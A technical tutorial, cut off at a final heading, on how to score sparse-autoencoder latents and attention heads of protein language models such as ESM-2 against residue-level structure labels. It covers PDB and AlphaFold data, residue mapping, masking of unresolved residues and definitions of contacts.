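# Scoring the latents and attention heads of protein models against residue-level protein structure

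## Proteins, structures and the inside of a protein model

Protein language models are neural networks that learn from the amino-acid sequences of proteins. Folding models are neural networks that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Both compute many intermediate numbers, some for a single position in the protein and some for a pair of positions. Many of these numbers track physical shape. For example, some are high where the chain coils into a helix, and others are high for two positions that touch. To measure this, researchers take a protein with a known structure, use its atomic coordinates to label each position or pair, and score how well the model's numbers match the labels.

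Scoring a latent or attention head means comparing the number it gives each position or pair of positions with a label from a structure. Measuring how well the two match is mostly arithmetic, with a few easy mistakes to avoid. Interpreting a match is harder, because it depends on where the labels came from and on what else could have produced the agreement.

### Chains, backbones and folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that share a common core and differ in their side chains. Cells build almost all proteins from twenty standard types of amino acid. Each amino acid has a central carbon atom, called the alpha carbon or Cα, which is bonded to a nitrogen group, a second carbon bonded to oxygen, and the side chain. When a cell joins two amino acids, the second carbon of one bonds to the nitrogen of the next, releasing a water molecule. The part of each amino acid that remains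 in the chain is called a residue. Biologists write each type as a letter (the precursor of human insulin begins MALWMRLLPLLA), and a protein language model usually takes one letter as one token, its unit of input.

The backbone is the repeating run of nitrogen, Cα and carbon atoms. The side chain starts with the beta carbon, Cβ, except in glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom. Many structural labels represent each residue by either its Cα or its Cβ atom. The Cα atoms trace the path of the chain, while the Cβ position also depends on which way the side chain points. Neighbouring Cα atoms are about 3.8 Å apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). Two residues are in contact when their chosen atoms lie within a cutoff distance, commonly 8 Å.

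Biochemists describe protein structure at four levels. The primary structure is the sequence of amino acids. Secondary structure means the local shapes, chiefly alpha helices and beta strands. In an alpha helix, hydrogen bonds tie each residue to the one four places further along. Beta strands lie side by side in sheets, and often bond to a strand from a distant part of the chain. Tertiary structure is the complete fold of one chain, and quaternary structure is the arrangement of several chains in a complex. A long chain often folds into several compact units, called domains, with flexible linkers between them.

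### Solved and predicted structures

Researchers deposit experimentally solved structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the single worldwide archive since 1971. For each atom it lists, an entry gives the element, atom name, residue, chain and three coordinates. The entry also records the experimental method and, for most methods, the resolution, which indicates the finest detail the data can support. Many entries include molecules other than protein, such as metal ions, cofactors and drugs, which make it possible to label binding sites.

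The Protein Data Bank had 251,806 entries on 1 April 2026, according to its American branch (RCSB PDB, 2026). About 81% came from X-ray crystallography, 13% from electron microscopy and 6% from nuclear magnetic resonance. X-ray crystallography infers atomic positions from how a crystal scatters X-rays. By 26 August the archive had 258,735 entries, according to the Japanese partner site PDBj. A few thousand of these entries contain only DNA or RNA.

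The AlphaFold Database (AFDB) is about 900 times larger. It holds structures that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's folding model, predicted for the sequences in UniProt, the standard public catalogue of proteins. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that runs the database with DeepMind, lists 241,070,489 predicted structures for version 6 in its *AlphaFold Database release notes*, up from 214,683,829 in version 4. For the 175 million entries whose sequence had not changed, EMBL-EBI carried over the old coordinates and relabelled them. Two studies that used different versions may therefore have scored against identical coordinates for most of their proteins. In September 2026 the home page, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, advertised "over 260 million" predictions, which probably also includes predicted complexes of several chains.

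An AFDB entry gives coordinates for a protein's atoms, usually without ligands. The coordinates are predicted rather than determined by experiment, and the entry includes an estimate of their error. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the current entry page, which shows the model coloured by per-residue confidence, a plot of the predicted error in the relative positions of parts of the protein, and the domain boundaries. The database now also supplies the alignment of related sequences from which AlphaFold computed the structure.

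AlphaFold's confidence score for each residue is pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. The underlying test compares a predicted structure with a solved one by checking, around each residue, how many of the distances to nearby Cα atoms the prediction reproduces within a set of tolerances. The two structures don't need to be superimposed. AlphaFold has no solved structure to compare with when it makes a prediction, so it estimates the test's result on a scale from 0 to 100. According to EMBL-EBI's training page *pLDDT*, both backbone and side chains are typically accurate above 90. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right, but some side chains are misplaced. Confidence is low from 50 to 70 and very low below 50.

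A low pLDDT score can mean that a region has no fixed structure, or that it has one AlphaFold lacked the information to predict. pLDDT alone does not distinguish the two cases. High scores can also mislead. The human protein 4E-BP2 folds into a helix only when it binds its partner, yet AlphaFold predicts the helix for the free protein with high confidence. EMBL-EBI notes that the bound structure was in AlphaFold's training set. Because pLDDT is a local measure, two domains can each score above 90 even when their predicted positions relative to each other are wrong, which would make any contact label between them unreliable.

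### Inside a protein language model

ESM-2, the model that most of the work on latents uses, is a masked language model. During training a program hides about 15% of the residues in a sequence, and the network outputs, for each hidden position, a probability for every amino-acid type. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = − Σ log p(true residue at i | visible residues),

with the sum running over the hidden positions i. No coordinates enter at any point. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, work with the smallest version, ESM-2 8M, which has about 8 million parameters. It turns each residue into a vector of 320 numbers and updates that vector through six successive layers. The vector at a given layer is the residue's activation, and it can depend on the sequence to both sides.

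Information passes between positions through attention heads. For each position i a head computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each position j a key vector kⱼ, both of length d. The attention weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

where m runs over all positions. The weights from one position sum to 1, and they set how much each other position contributes to the update of vector i. A protein of length L thus yields an L × L table of weights for every head, which has the same form as a table of which residues touch which. The forms differ in one respect: contact is mutual, while aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ can be quite different.

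ESMFold is a folding model built on ESM-2. It takes ESM-2's activations as input, refines a vector for every residue and another for every pair of residues, and converts the result into coordinates. Unlike AlphaFold 2, which needs an alignment of related sequences, ESMFold works from a single sequence and relies on what ESM-2 learned from millions of others. Its folding layers are trained on coordinates, so finding structure in them is much less surprising than finding it in ESM-2, which was trained without coordinates.

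The 320 numbers are hard to read one at a time. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives the usual explanation, for a network with 480 units: there are more features to encode than units, so each unit responds to several unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that rewrites the activation vector in a much longer code, most of whose entries are zero. Setlur and colleagues trained one for each layer of ESM-2 8M, going from 320 numbers to 10,240. If x is the activation of one residue, the SAE computes

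f(x) = ReLU(Ex + b),  x̂ = Df(x) + c.

Here E is a matrix with 10,240 rows, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of E defines a direction in the space of activations, and the matching latent is positive only when x has a large enough component in that direction. D maps the code back to 320 numbers. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction.

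(Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, print 10,420 latents for their SAEs on the same model. That is likely a slip, since 32 × 320 is 10,240.)

For a protein of 300 residues, a latent gives 300 numbers, one per residue and nearly all zero, which are compared with a structural label. The training objective has no term for structure or biology, so scoring is needed to find out whether a given latent corresponds to anything a biologist would recognise.

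### Why sequences carry information about shape

Suppose residues 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein and attract each other because they have opposite charges. A mutation that flips the charge at 20 weakens the fold, and a second mutation that flips the charge at 75 repairs it. The surviving relatives of this protein will therefore tend to have opposite charges at the two positions, and in an alignment of their sequences the two columns will vary together, a pattern called coevolution.

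Mutual information measures how strongly two columns go together:

I(20, 75) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ ( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ),

where a and b run over the amino-acid types at the two positions. If half the relatives have lysine (positive) at 20 with glutamate (negative) at 75, and the other half have the reverse, I is exactly 1 bit. Now hide position 20 and predict it. Without position 75 the best available guess is fifty-fifty, which costs 1 bit of loss. With position 75 the answer is certain and the loss is zero. The saving equals the mutual information, so training on masked residues directly rewards a network for linking positions that coevolve, and an attention head is a natural place for the link.

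Some amino acids occur more often in helices, and residues that repel water tend to end up in the protein's interior. A stretch of sequence therefore also contains clues to its own secondary structure and exposure to water that don't depend on long-range links.

The network can do all of this without computing physical forces. Simon and Zou cite recent evidence that protein language models mainly store coevolutionary patterns and do not learn the underlying physics. Even a head that tracked coevolution perfectly would make mistakes in detecting contacts, because residues can coevolve without touching. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may vary together without being in contact. Positions can also coevolve through shared function or shared ancestry.

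### Scoring a match

In an example protein of 20 residues, 4 line a binding pocket, so the base rate is 4/20, or 0.20. One latent has values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the pocket residues, 0.6 and 0.3 on two residues outside the pocket, and zero on the other 14.

If the latent counts as firing above 0.2, it fires on 5 residues, 3 of them in the pocket. Precision, the share of firings that are in the pocket, is 3/5. Recall, the share of pocket residues the latent fires on, is 3/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.67. Changing the threshold can change all three values.

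Two other scores use the whole ranking instead of a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen pocket residue has a higher value than a randomly chosen residue outside the pocket. The pocket residue has the higher value in 61 of the 4 × 16 = 64 such pairs, so AUROC is 0.95, against 0.5 for guessing. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at the rank of each pocket residue, which here gives (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/6)/4 = 0.85. Guessing would give about the base rate.

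A longer protein could have the same 4 pocket residues but ten times as many residues outside the pocket, with the latent wrongly firing on the same proportion of the non-pocket residues.

| | 20 residues | 164 residues |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Precision (threshold 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Recall (threshold 0.2) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 (threshold 0.2) | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
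| PR-AUC | 0.85 | 0.60 |

AUROC has not changed, although most of the latent's firings are now wrong. Structural labels, especially contacts, are often rare, so a high AUROC alone is weak evidence of a usable detector. PR-AUC does reflect the change, but it means little without the base rate. Setlur and colleagues reverse the usual setup and use the shape of the nearby backbone to predict where a latent fires. Their latents fire on about 1% of residues, so random guessing gets a PR-AUC of about 0.01. A PR-AUC of 0.20 would be twenty times chance there, but no better than chance in the 20-residue protein.

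A latent can also get a low F1 score because it is more specific than its label. Simon and Zou found one that fires on just two positions in the tyrosine recombinases, a family of DNA-cutting enzymes. Every firing falls inside the labelled domain, so precision is perfect, but the domain is hundreds of residues long, so recall is 0.011. Plain F1 is about 0.02, even though the latent looks like a very clean detector. Simon and Zou adjust their recall to allow for this.

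A latent can also score well for a trivial reason. Valine repels water and usually sits in a protein's interior, so a latent that fired on every valine and nothing else would beat the base rate against a "buried" label while encoding only which amino acid is in the input. If the structures are predicted, the evaluation may also be circular, because the labels come from another model that may have been trained on much the same data as the model under study.

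## From a structure file to labels that line up with the model's tokens

To score a latent on a protein of 120 residues, a researcher needs 120 latent values and 120 labels in the same order. The model supplies the values directly, but the labels take more work because a PDB entry describes a physical sample. The sample may contain only part of the natural protein, and it may also include extra residues that help with purification and stretches that the experiment could not locate. Mistakes at this stage usually produce wrong scores without an error message.

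### Choosing the entry, the chain and the assembly

Many proteins have more than one entry. *Unified access to up-to-date residue-level annotations from UniProtKB and other biological databases* (Choudhary, Anyango and colleagues, 2023) counts over 200,000 entries for about 61,000 UniProt sequences, an average of more than three per protein. Researchers usually choose among them by method and resolution. For example, the dataset behind NetSurfP-2.0, a predictor of secondary structure and solvent accessibility, contains only crystal structures at 2.5 Å or better.

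The experimental method also affects which residues are missing. X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy combine signals from many copies of a protein, so a region that differs from copy to copy blurs out, and the entry has no coordinates for it. Entries from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) usually contain several alternative models, and flexible regions appear in these, often in very different positions, according to RCSB PDB's *Guide to Understanding PDB Data*. A floppy tail can therefore get a label from an NMR entry but none from a crystallography or microscopy entry. A few entries, such as the potassium channel 1f6g, list only Cα atoms, which are enough to compute contacts between Cα atoms but not solvent accessibility.

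Each protein chain in an entry has an identifier such as A or B. Chains with the same sequence can have different gaps, so it makes sense to take the most complete copy and count the protein once.

The chains in the file may not match the biological assembly, the complex that functions in the organism. Crystallographers usually deposit the asymmetric unit, the smallest unique portion of the crystal. Haemoglobin, for example, works as a group of four chains, but some of its entries contain two and others eight or more. The entry also lists the rotations and shifts that generate the biological assembly. A script that reads only one chain will label interface residues as exposed to water when a partner chain covers them, and it will miss every contact between chains.

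Sometimes the right assembly is uncertain. For entry 3fad, a crystal of the enzyme T4 lysozyme, the depositors and the software both give a single chain, but RCSB PDB notes that the software also predicts a possible pair of chains. Proteopedia's *Biological Unit* suggests trusting the depositors' assembly more when it has a different number of chains from the asymmetric unit.

Under the curation rules of wwPDB (2025), the consortium that runs the archive, a ligand takes the identifier of the nearest chain, or a random one if several are equally near. A script that keeps only atoms marked "A" can therefore delete a ligand that touches chain A.

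### The sample sequence and the residues with coordinates

An entry contains a sequence record and a list of atoms, and the two often differ. The sequence record must cover the whole sample, including tags and residues without coordinates. Proteopedia's *Missing residues and incomplete sidechains* estimates that about 90% of experimental models lack some residues that were in the sample.

The model should read the full sequence. Taking the sequence from the atom list instead joins the two ends of every gap, and the blog post *Residue Level Mapping without using SIFTS* warns that this worsens predictions for nearby residues, because the model no longer has their true context. Joining the ends also makes sequence separations wrong. If residues 61 to 70 are missing, residues 60 and 71 are adjacent in the atom list but 11 positions apart in the chain, so a contact score that excludes close neighbours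 would wrongly discard that pair.

Even the sequence record can be incomplete. When depositors don't know exactly what was in the sample, for example because an enzyme cut the protein, the wwPDB has them give a sequence that matches the coordinates and explain this in a remark. Such entries are best left out.

### Mapping the numbers

The current file format, mmCIF, has two numbering schemes. The wwPDB number starts at 1 and increases by one with each residue in the sample sequence. The depositor chooses the author number. RCSB PDB's *Primary Sequences and the PDB Format* allows any number, including zero and negative ones. Some depositors also add letters called insertion codes, so 52, 52A and 52B are three different residues. Code that indexes residues by author number alone will overwrite two of them. The wwPDB number is the safer index because it is also the residue's position in the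 sample sequence.

Positions in the sample sequence must also be mapped to UniProt positions when the model reads the natural sequence from UniProt or some labels come from there. About 58% of PDB structures contain only a fragment of the protein, according to Choudhary and colleagues, so position 1 of the sample may be position 200 of the UniProt sequence. The standard resource is SIFTS (Structure Integration with Function, Taxonomy and Sequences), which EMBL-EBI and UniProt have run since 2002 and update weekly. It aligns the two sequences and lists the matching positions. In *SIFTS*, Dana, Gutmanas and colleagues (2018) describe a separate file that covers only residues with coordinates.

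*PDBe‐SIFTS* (Bellaiche, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of entry 1cbs, where the aspartate with author number 116 is residue 117 in UniProt, probably because the depositors did not count the initial methionine. Using author numbers as UniProt positions would shift every label in that chain by one residue.

SIFTS alignments can be wrong. Entry 2xde has no coordinates for residues 87 to 96, and the original alignment placed a single glycine in the middle of that gap. The new version checks that consecutive residues are bonded by requiring the carbon of one to lie within 1.42 Å of the nitrogen of the next. A typical bond is about 1.33 Å long. Bellaiche and colleagues found this kind of fault in about 2% of chain alignments. That is too few to change an average much, but the faults could affect the score of a latent that fires on only a handful of proteins.

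It can also be hard to choose the right UniProt sequence. Many genes produce several versions of a protein, called isoforms, and UniProt treats one as canonical. Dana and colleagues found that 727 of the 7,202 human proteins in the PDB matched another isoform better than the canonical one. Some structures also contain artificial proteins. The single chain in entry 6s50 contains two copies of streptavidin, so each UniProt position corresponds to two residues in the structure, and their labels may differ.

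### Tags, mutations and residues that break the count

An expression tag is a short stretch of residues, often a run of histidines, that researchers add to help purify a protein. It has no UniProt position. If the model's input is the sample sequence, the tag should stay in it so that the positions still line up, but it is sensible to leave the tag out of the score because it is not part of the natural protein.

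Depositors also record deliberate mutations, such as Y20K, which replaces the tyrosine at position 20 with lysine. The UniProt sequence still has tyrosine there, so it doesn't match the structure. Either the model's input should be the sample sequence, or the scorer should exclude that position.

Modified amino acids need translating to their parent type, such as selenomethionine to methionine. The file format groups these residues with ligands and water, so a script that keeps only standard amino acids will create gaps that are not in the structure.

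Two rarer cases change the number of labels. In the fluorescent protein 1yjf, residues 65, 66 and 67 have reacted to form one chemical group, which takes up one place in the sequence record. A label list built from that record puts every later label two places too early. In entry 5ZA2, position 58 is serine in some copies of the protein and phosphoserine in others. The file has a row for each, so a script that adds one label per row puts every later label one place too late.

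An atom can also have alternate positions, and the usual rule is to keep the more common one. In one of wwPDB's examples, the Cα of a glutamate is in one place in 58% of copies and about 0.1 Å away in the other 42%. The choice hardly matters for the backbone here, but side chains can move much further.

Tokens that the model adds can also shift the labels out of alignment. ESM-2 adds a marker before the first residue and another after the last, so a 120-residue protein yields 122 activation vectors. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, exclude attention to such markers from their analysis. They also cut sequences longer than 512 residues, about 6% of their proteins, and the labels for those proteins then need the same cut.

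A quick test catches most of these errors. At every position with coordinates, the amino acid in the structure should match the letter in the model's input, apart from known mutations. After a one-place shift, only about 6% of letters would match by chance.

### Why unresolved residues need a mask

A residue without coordinates has no known label. Labeling it negative goes beyond the experimental evidence and is often wrong. For example, the protease of SIV, a relative of HIV, has two loops that are too flexible to appear in entry 1az5, where the active site is empty. In entry 1yti, where an inhibitor is bound, the same loops hold a stable shape and are visible. RCSB PDB notes that missing loops are often part of an active site or binding site, which a pocket label should mark.

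The remedy is a mask, a list with mᵢ = 1 where the label is known and 0 elsewhere. If fᵢ is 1 where the latent fires and yᵢ is 1 where the label is positive, precision becomes

precision = Σ mᵢ fᵢ yᵢ / Σ mᵢ fᵢ,

and recall uses the same mask. Positions with mᵢ = 0 drop out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

For example, a sample might have 120 residues, with a tag at positions 1 to 8. Positions 1 to 5 and a loop at 61 to 70 are unresolved. The mask removes these 15 residues and the three resolved tag residues (6 to 8), which leaves 102. Ten of the 102 line a binding pocket: 30, 33, 34, 52, 55, 56, 80, 83, 84 and 101.

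A latent fires on 12 residues: 30, 33, 34, 45, 52, 55, 63, 64, 66, 80, 83 and 84. Eight are in the pocket, one (45) is a resolved residue outside it, and three are in the missing loop. If a script doesn't account for the start marker, it compares each label with the latent's value on the previous residue. Only the firings at 33, 55 and 83 then still count as hits, because only they are followed by a pocket residue.

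| Treatment | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positions, mask applied | 8/9 = 0.89 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Unresolved residues called negative | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Labels one place off, mask applied | 3/9 = 0.33 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Both mistakes | 3/12 = 0.25 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

The shift does more damage. It would do less to a label that covers long runs, such as a helix, because most residues in a run have a neighbour with the same label. The wrong negatives are harder to notice because the scores still look reasonable. If a structure with a ligand later showed that residues 63, 64 and 66 also line the pocket, the latent's true precision would be 11/12, or 0.92. With masking, however, a latent that fires only in flexible loops may get no score.

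A pair of residues can be labeled only if both have known positions. The mask in this example removes 15% of residues but 28% of pairs, leaving 5,151 of 7,140 pairs.

A residue's coordinates can be unreliable or incomplete. Some refinement programs fill in missing residues with an occupancy of zero, and wwPDB warns that the positions of these residues may be unreliable, so the mask should cover them. Other residues have a backbone but lack part of the side chain. They can keep a label based on Cα, but their solvent accessibility, computed from the atoms present, would be wrong.

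Missing annotations need the same care as missing coordinates. In June 2021 wwPDB stopped generating binding-site records for new entries, so a newer entry without such a record may well contain a binding site.

### What AlphaFold entries simplify

Most of this work is unnecessary with AFDB. An entry normally covers the full UniProt sequence in UniProt numbering, with one set of coordinates per residue and no tags, mutations or gaps, so the i-th label belongs to the i-th letter. The full sequence may include parts that the cell later cuts off, and AlphaFold predicts coordinates for these too.

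Standard AlphaFold entries lack partner chains and ligands, so interface residues look exposed and pocket labels must come from elsewhere. They also lack any experimental sign of disorder. A crystal structure has a gap where the chain is flexible, but AlphaFold assigns coordinates to every residue, and flexible regions often appear as long, loose ribbons. Unless these regions are masked, a labelling program treats them as real geometry.

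The usual substitute is to mask residues by pLDDT, which the coordinate file stores for each residue. A cutoff of 70 suits backbone labels such as secondary structure, and 90 suits labels that depend on side chains, such as the exact atoms lining a pocket. For a contact, both residues should pass, so if 80% of a protein's residues pass, only about 64% of its pairs do.

The stricter cutoff can remove many residues. Setlur and colleagues report a median pLDDT of 91.35 for the structures they use from Swiss-Prot, the manually reviewed part of UniProt. If that median is over residues, a cutoff of 90 would remove a little under half of them. Either cutoff also biases the set towards rigid, well-predicted regions, so the share of residues that pass should be reported with the score.

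### Removing near-copies

Some families of related proteins appear many times in both the PDB and UniProt. Suppose a set has 100 proteins with ten pocket residues each, where 60 are near-copies from one family and the other 40 are unrelated to that family or to each other. A latent that marks the pocket perfectly in that one family and never fires elsewhere has a recall of 0.60. If only one protein is kept from each family, its recall falls to 1/41, or 0.02. Including the near-copies makes a latent tied to one family look like a general pocket detector.

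To prevent this, researchers cluster the sequences and keep one from each cluster. Sequence identity is the share of aligned positions with the same amino acid, and coverage is the share of each sequence that the alignment spans. Setlur and colleagues cluster Swiss-Prot at 30% identity and 80% coverage of both sequences, then sample 50,000 proteins, at most one per cluster. The coverage condition keeps two long proteins from being grouped together just because they share one short domain.

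Clusters also matter for splitting the data. Picking the best of 10,240 latents, or the best firing threshold, is a kind of fitting, so the final score should come from proteins that weren't used to make the choice. A random split doesn't ensure this, because the selection set may contain a near-copy of almost every test protein. A homology-aware split instead assigns each whole cluster to either the selection set or the test set. It does not remove proteins whose sequences were in ESM-2's training data, but that training did not include their structural labels.

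Proteins below 30% sequence identity can still share a fold, so stricter splits use CATH, a database that sorts domains by class, architecture, topology (the overall fold) and homologous superfamily. Holding out whole topologies tests whether a latent picks up a structural property across unrelated folds. It is the wrong test for a latent specific to one family, because that latent may fire only on one side of the split.

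CATH classifies domains, and a domain need not be continuous in sequence. In the bacterial enzyme in entry 1qmh, a small domain at residues 186 to 276 interrupts a larger one, which covers 5 to 182 and 277 to 337. Feeding only the larger domain to a language model would join two pieces that are far apart in the real chain. It is better to run the whole chain through the model and then mask the residues outside the domain.

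### Ready-made sets

Several datasets are already prepared this way. TAPE (Tasks Assessing Protein Embeddings), a 2019 benchmark for protein models, includes two of them. Vig and colleagues used both to study attention, and built a third by adding binding-site labels from the PDB to the proteins in the secondary-structure dataset.

| Set | Labels | Training proteins | Validation proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
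| ProteinNet, TAPE version | Coordinates, used for contacts | 25,299 | 224 |
| NetSurfP-2.0, TAPE version | Secondary structure | 8,678 | 2,170 |
| Binding sites, Vig and colleagues | Binding sites and chemical modifications | 5,734 | 1,418 |

ProteinNet's versions correspond to rounds of CASP, a regular blind test of structure prediction. Each version uses that round's targets as the test set and otherwise contains only structures available before the round. A mask marks the residues without coordinates. TAPE uses the version for the twelfth round, in 2016, and filters it at 30% sequence identity. The NetSurfP-2.0 set has a stricter filter of 25%, and its labels come from DSSP.

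For the third set, Vig and colleagues dropped every protein without annotations instead of treating it as having no binding sites. They then drew 5,000 random proteins from each training split to analyse attention. Using a training split was legitimate because the language models were not trained on the labels and the analysis did not fit anything to them.

CATH-based splits come from work on protein design. In a widely used version from 2019, Ingraham and colleagues started from chains with at most 40% identity and kept each topology within a single split.

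These sets are all old. The PDB had just over 145,000 entries when Dana and colleagues wrote in 2018, so more than 40% of today's archive is newer. Anyone building a new set should save the SIFTS files and each entry's version number, since the mappings change weekly and depositors can replace their coordinates.

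## What counts as a contact

A contact map is a table of zeros and ones that records which pairs of residues in a protein lie close together. To compute one, a script picks an atom to represent each residue, reads its coordinates xᵢ from the structure, and measures the straight-line distance for every pair:

dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,  Cᵢⱼ = 1 if dᵢⱼ < 8 Å, otherwise 0.

Contact is symmetric, so each pair needs to be counted only once, with i < j. The score covers only unmasked pairs whose sequence separation |i − j| is at least some minimum, usually 6. Studies of protein models differ in the atom, distance cutoff and minimum separation they use.

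### Which atom, and how close

The usual convention comes from CASP, the blind test of structure prediction. According to Prediction Center's *RR Results Table HELP*, two residues are in contact if their Cβ atoms are less than 8 Å apart, with Cα used for glycine, which has no Cβ. Glycine makes up 7.1% of the residues in the data of Vig and colleagues, so a script that leaves it out instead of using Cα would lose about 14% of pairs. Some programs instead use glycine's backbone atoms to calculate where a Cβ would be.

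The choice between Cα and Cβ matters because Cβ sits about 1.5 Å from Cα, in the direction of the side chain. If two Cα atoms are 7 Å apart, the Cβ atoms are about 4 Å apart when the side chains point straight at each other and about 10 Å apart when they point straight away. With an 8 Å cutoff, both pairs are contacts by Cα, but only the pair with facing side chains is a contact by Cβ. If the Cα atoms are 10 Å apart and the side chains face each other, the Cβ atoms are about 7 Å apart, so the pair is a contact only by Cβ.

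Contacts between side chains produce a much stronger coevolution signal than contacts between backbones, which favours Cβ for scoring a protein language model. Cα, however, works when side chains are missing. *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) fine-tunes a general-purpose chat model to predict backbone coordinates and scores the model's attention heads against Cα contacts at 8 Å. Vig and colleagues also use 8 Å but do not name the atom, so readers cannot reproduce their labels exactly from the paper alone.

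A third option uses all heavy atoms (every atom except hydrogen). Two residues are in contact if any heavy atom of one lies within about 5 Å of any heavy atom of the other. This cutoff has a physical basis. In *Origins of coevolution between residues distant in protein 3D structures*, Anishchenko, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2017) plotted the closest heavy-atom distance for strongly coevolving pairs. They found one peak at 2.8 Å, the length of a hydrogen bond, and another at 3.7 Å, where two water-repelling side chains pack together. A 5 Å cutoff includes both peaks. This definition also counts residues whose long side chains touch at their tips while their Cβ atoms are more than 8 Å apart, but it needs complete and accurate side chains.

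These definitions overlap a good deal. In *Discussion* on the CASP forum, akryshtafovych (2018) reports an in-house analysis of the Cβ rule, the heavy-atom rule and a third rule based on atomic radii. At least 80% of the contacts under one rule were also contacts under another. A head that detected heavy-atom contacts perfectly might therefore reach a precision of only about 0.8 against Cβ labels.

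In the same thread, a contributor called djones prefers the heavy-atom rule for interpreting coevolution and the Cβ rule for building structures. He adds that most contact predictors were trained on Cβ labels, so testing them on any other definition gives arbitrary results. That argument applies less to the attention heads of a model like ESM-2, which was trained without contact labels. For those heads, the best reason to use Cβ at 8 Å is to keep results comparable with earlier work.

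Raising the cutoff from 8 Å to 12 Å changes the label more than changing the atom does. A 12 Å sphere has 3.4 times the volume of an 8 Å sphere, so if residues filled space evenly, there would be about 3.4 times as many contacts, though the real factor depends on the protein's size and shape. Many of the added pairs don't touch, and some have another residue between them. A 12 Å map is better seen as a map of neighbourhoods, and the same predictions will have a higher precision against it than against an 8 Å map.

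### Why near neighbours have to go

Consecutive Cα atoms are about 3.8 Å apart, so Cα atoms two positions apart in the sequence are at most about 7.6 Å apart. Every pair at sequence separation 1 or 2 is therefore a contact under an 8 Å Cα cutoff, whatever the fold. A 200-residue protein has 397 such pairs, about as many as its contacts at separation 6 or more.

Helices add more. In an ideal alpha helix the Cα atoms lie on a spiral of radius 2.3 Å, and each residue turns 100° around the axis and rises 1.5 Å along it. Two residues k positions apart differ by an angle of 100k degrees and a height of 1.5k Å. The chord across a circle of radius r is 2r sin(θ/2), and Pythagoras combines it with the height:

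d(k)² = (2 × 2.3 × sin(50k°))² + (1.5k)².

At k = 4 the angle is 400°, just past a full turn, so the chord is only 1.6 Å. The height is 6 Å, which gives a distance of 6.2 Å.

| Separation k | Chord (Å) | Rise (Å) | Cα distance (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 12.4 |

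With an 8 Å cutoff, every pair of residues at separation 3 or 4 inside a helix counts as a contact. The Cβ atoms are further from the axis, at about 3.3 Å, but the same formula still puts separations 3 and 4 under 8 Å and separation 5 above it.

A head that always attends four positions back, whatever the sequence, picks 196 pairs in a 200-residue protein. If the protein has five helices of 16 residues each, 12 pairs in each helix are certain to be contacts, so the head's precision is at least 60/196, or 0.31. In a protein that was one long helix, its precision would be 1. Such a head has learned nothing about how the chain folds back on itself, and requiring paired residues to be at least 6 positions apart in the sequence removes every pair it picks.

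A minimum sequence separation of 6 suits an 8 Å cutoff but not a 12 Å one. As the table shows, residues 6 or 7 positions apart in a helix are less than 12 Å from each other, so they would count as contacts only because they are close in the sequence. Setlur and colleagues use both cutoffs and avoid this problem by ignoring the ten residues on either side of the one they are labelling.

A scorer can also either drop pairs that are close in sequence or count them as negatives, and the two choices give very different precision. Suppose a head has 100 strong links, 60 to adjacent residues and 40 to residues at least 6 positions away, and 30 of those 40 are contacts. Precision is 30/40, or 0.75, if the scorer drops the adjacent pairs, and 30/100, or 0.30, if it counts them as negatives. Vig and colleagues count them as negatives, because they require contacts to be at least 6 positions apart but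 divide by all of a head's strong links. Their figure is therefore the share of the head's strong attention that goes to contacts, while the filtered figure describes only its longer links.

### Short, medium and long range

CASP divides the remaining contacts into short range (separation 6 to 11), medium range (12 to 23) and long range (24 or more). A short-range contact often joins two strands connected by a tight turn. Long-range contacts constrain the overall fold most, so assessors give them the most weight.

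The boundaries vary slightly between papers. *Evaluating Contact Prediction Methods* starts short range above 6 and long range above 24, so it counts a pair at separation 24 as medium range, while CASP counts it as long range. Setlur and colleagues call anything above 12 long range. They have already excluded separations up to 10, so their long-range count differs from their full count only by the pairs at 11 and 12. Their printed formula also uses j − i rather than |j − i|, which would count only residues further along the chain, though that may just be a slip in the notation.

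Even a minimum separation of 24 residues may be too low for some purposes. Andras Fiser, who assessed contact predictions for the 2018 round of CASP, argued in akryshtafovych's thread that in all-helical proteins many pairs above 24 merely join one helix to the next. He suggested looking at pairs more than 50 apart. Another contributor, kad-ecoli, replied that in the helical target T0870-D1, 101 of the 102 long-range contacts have separations from 24 to 49. Most predictors still struggled with this target, so these contacts are not trivial to predict. A minimum of 50 would have left only one contact to score.

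### The base rate falls with length

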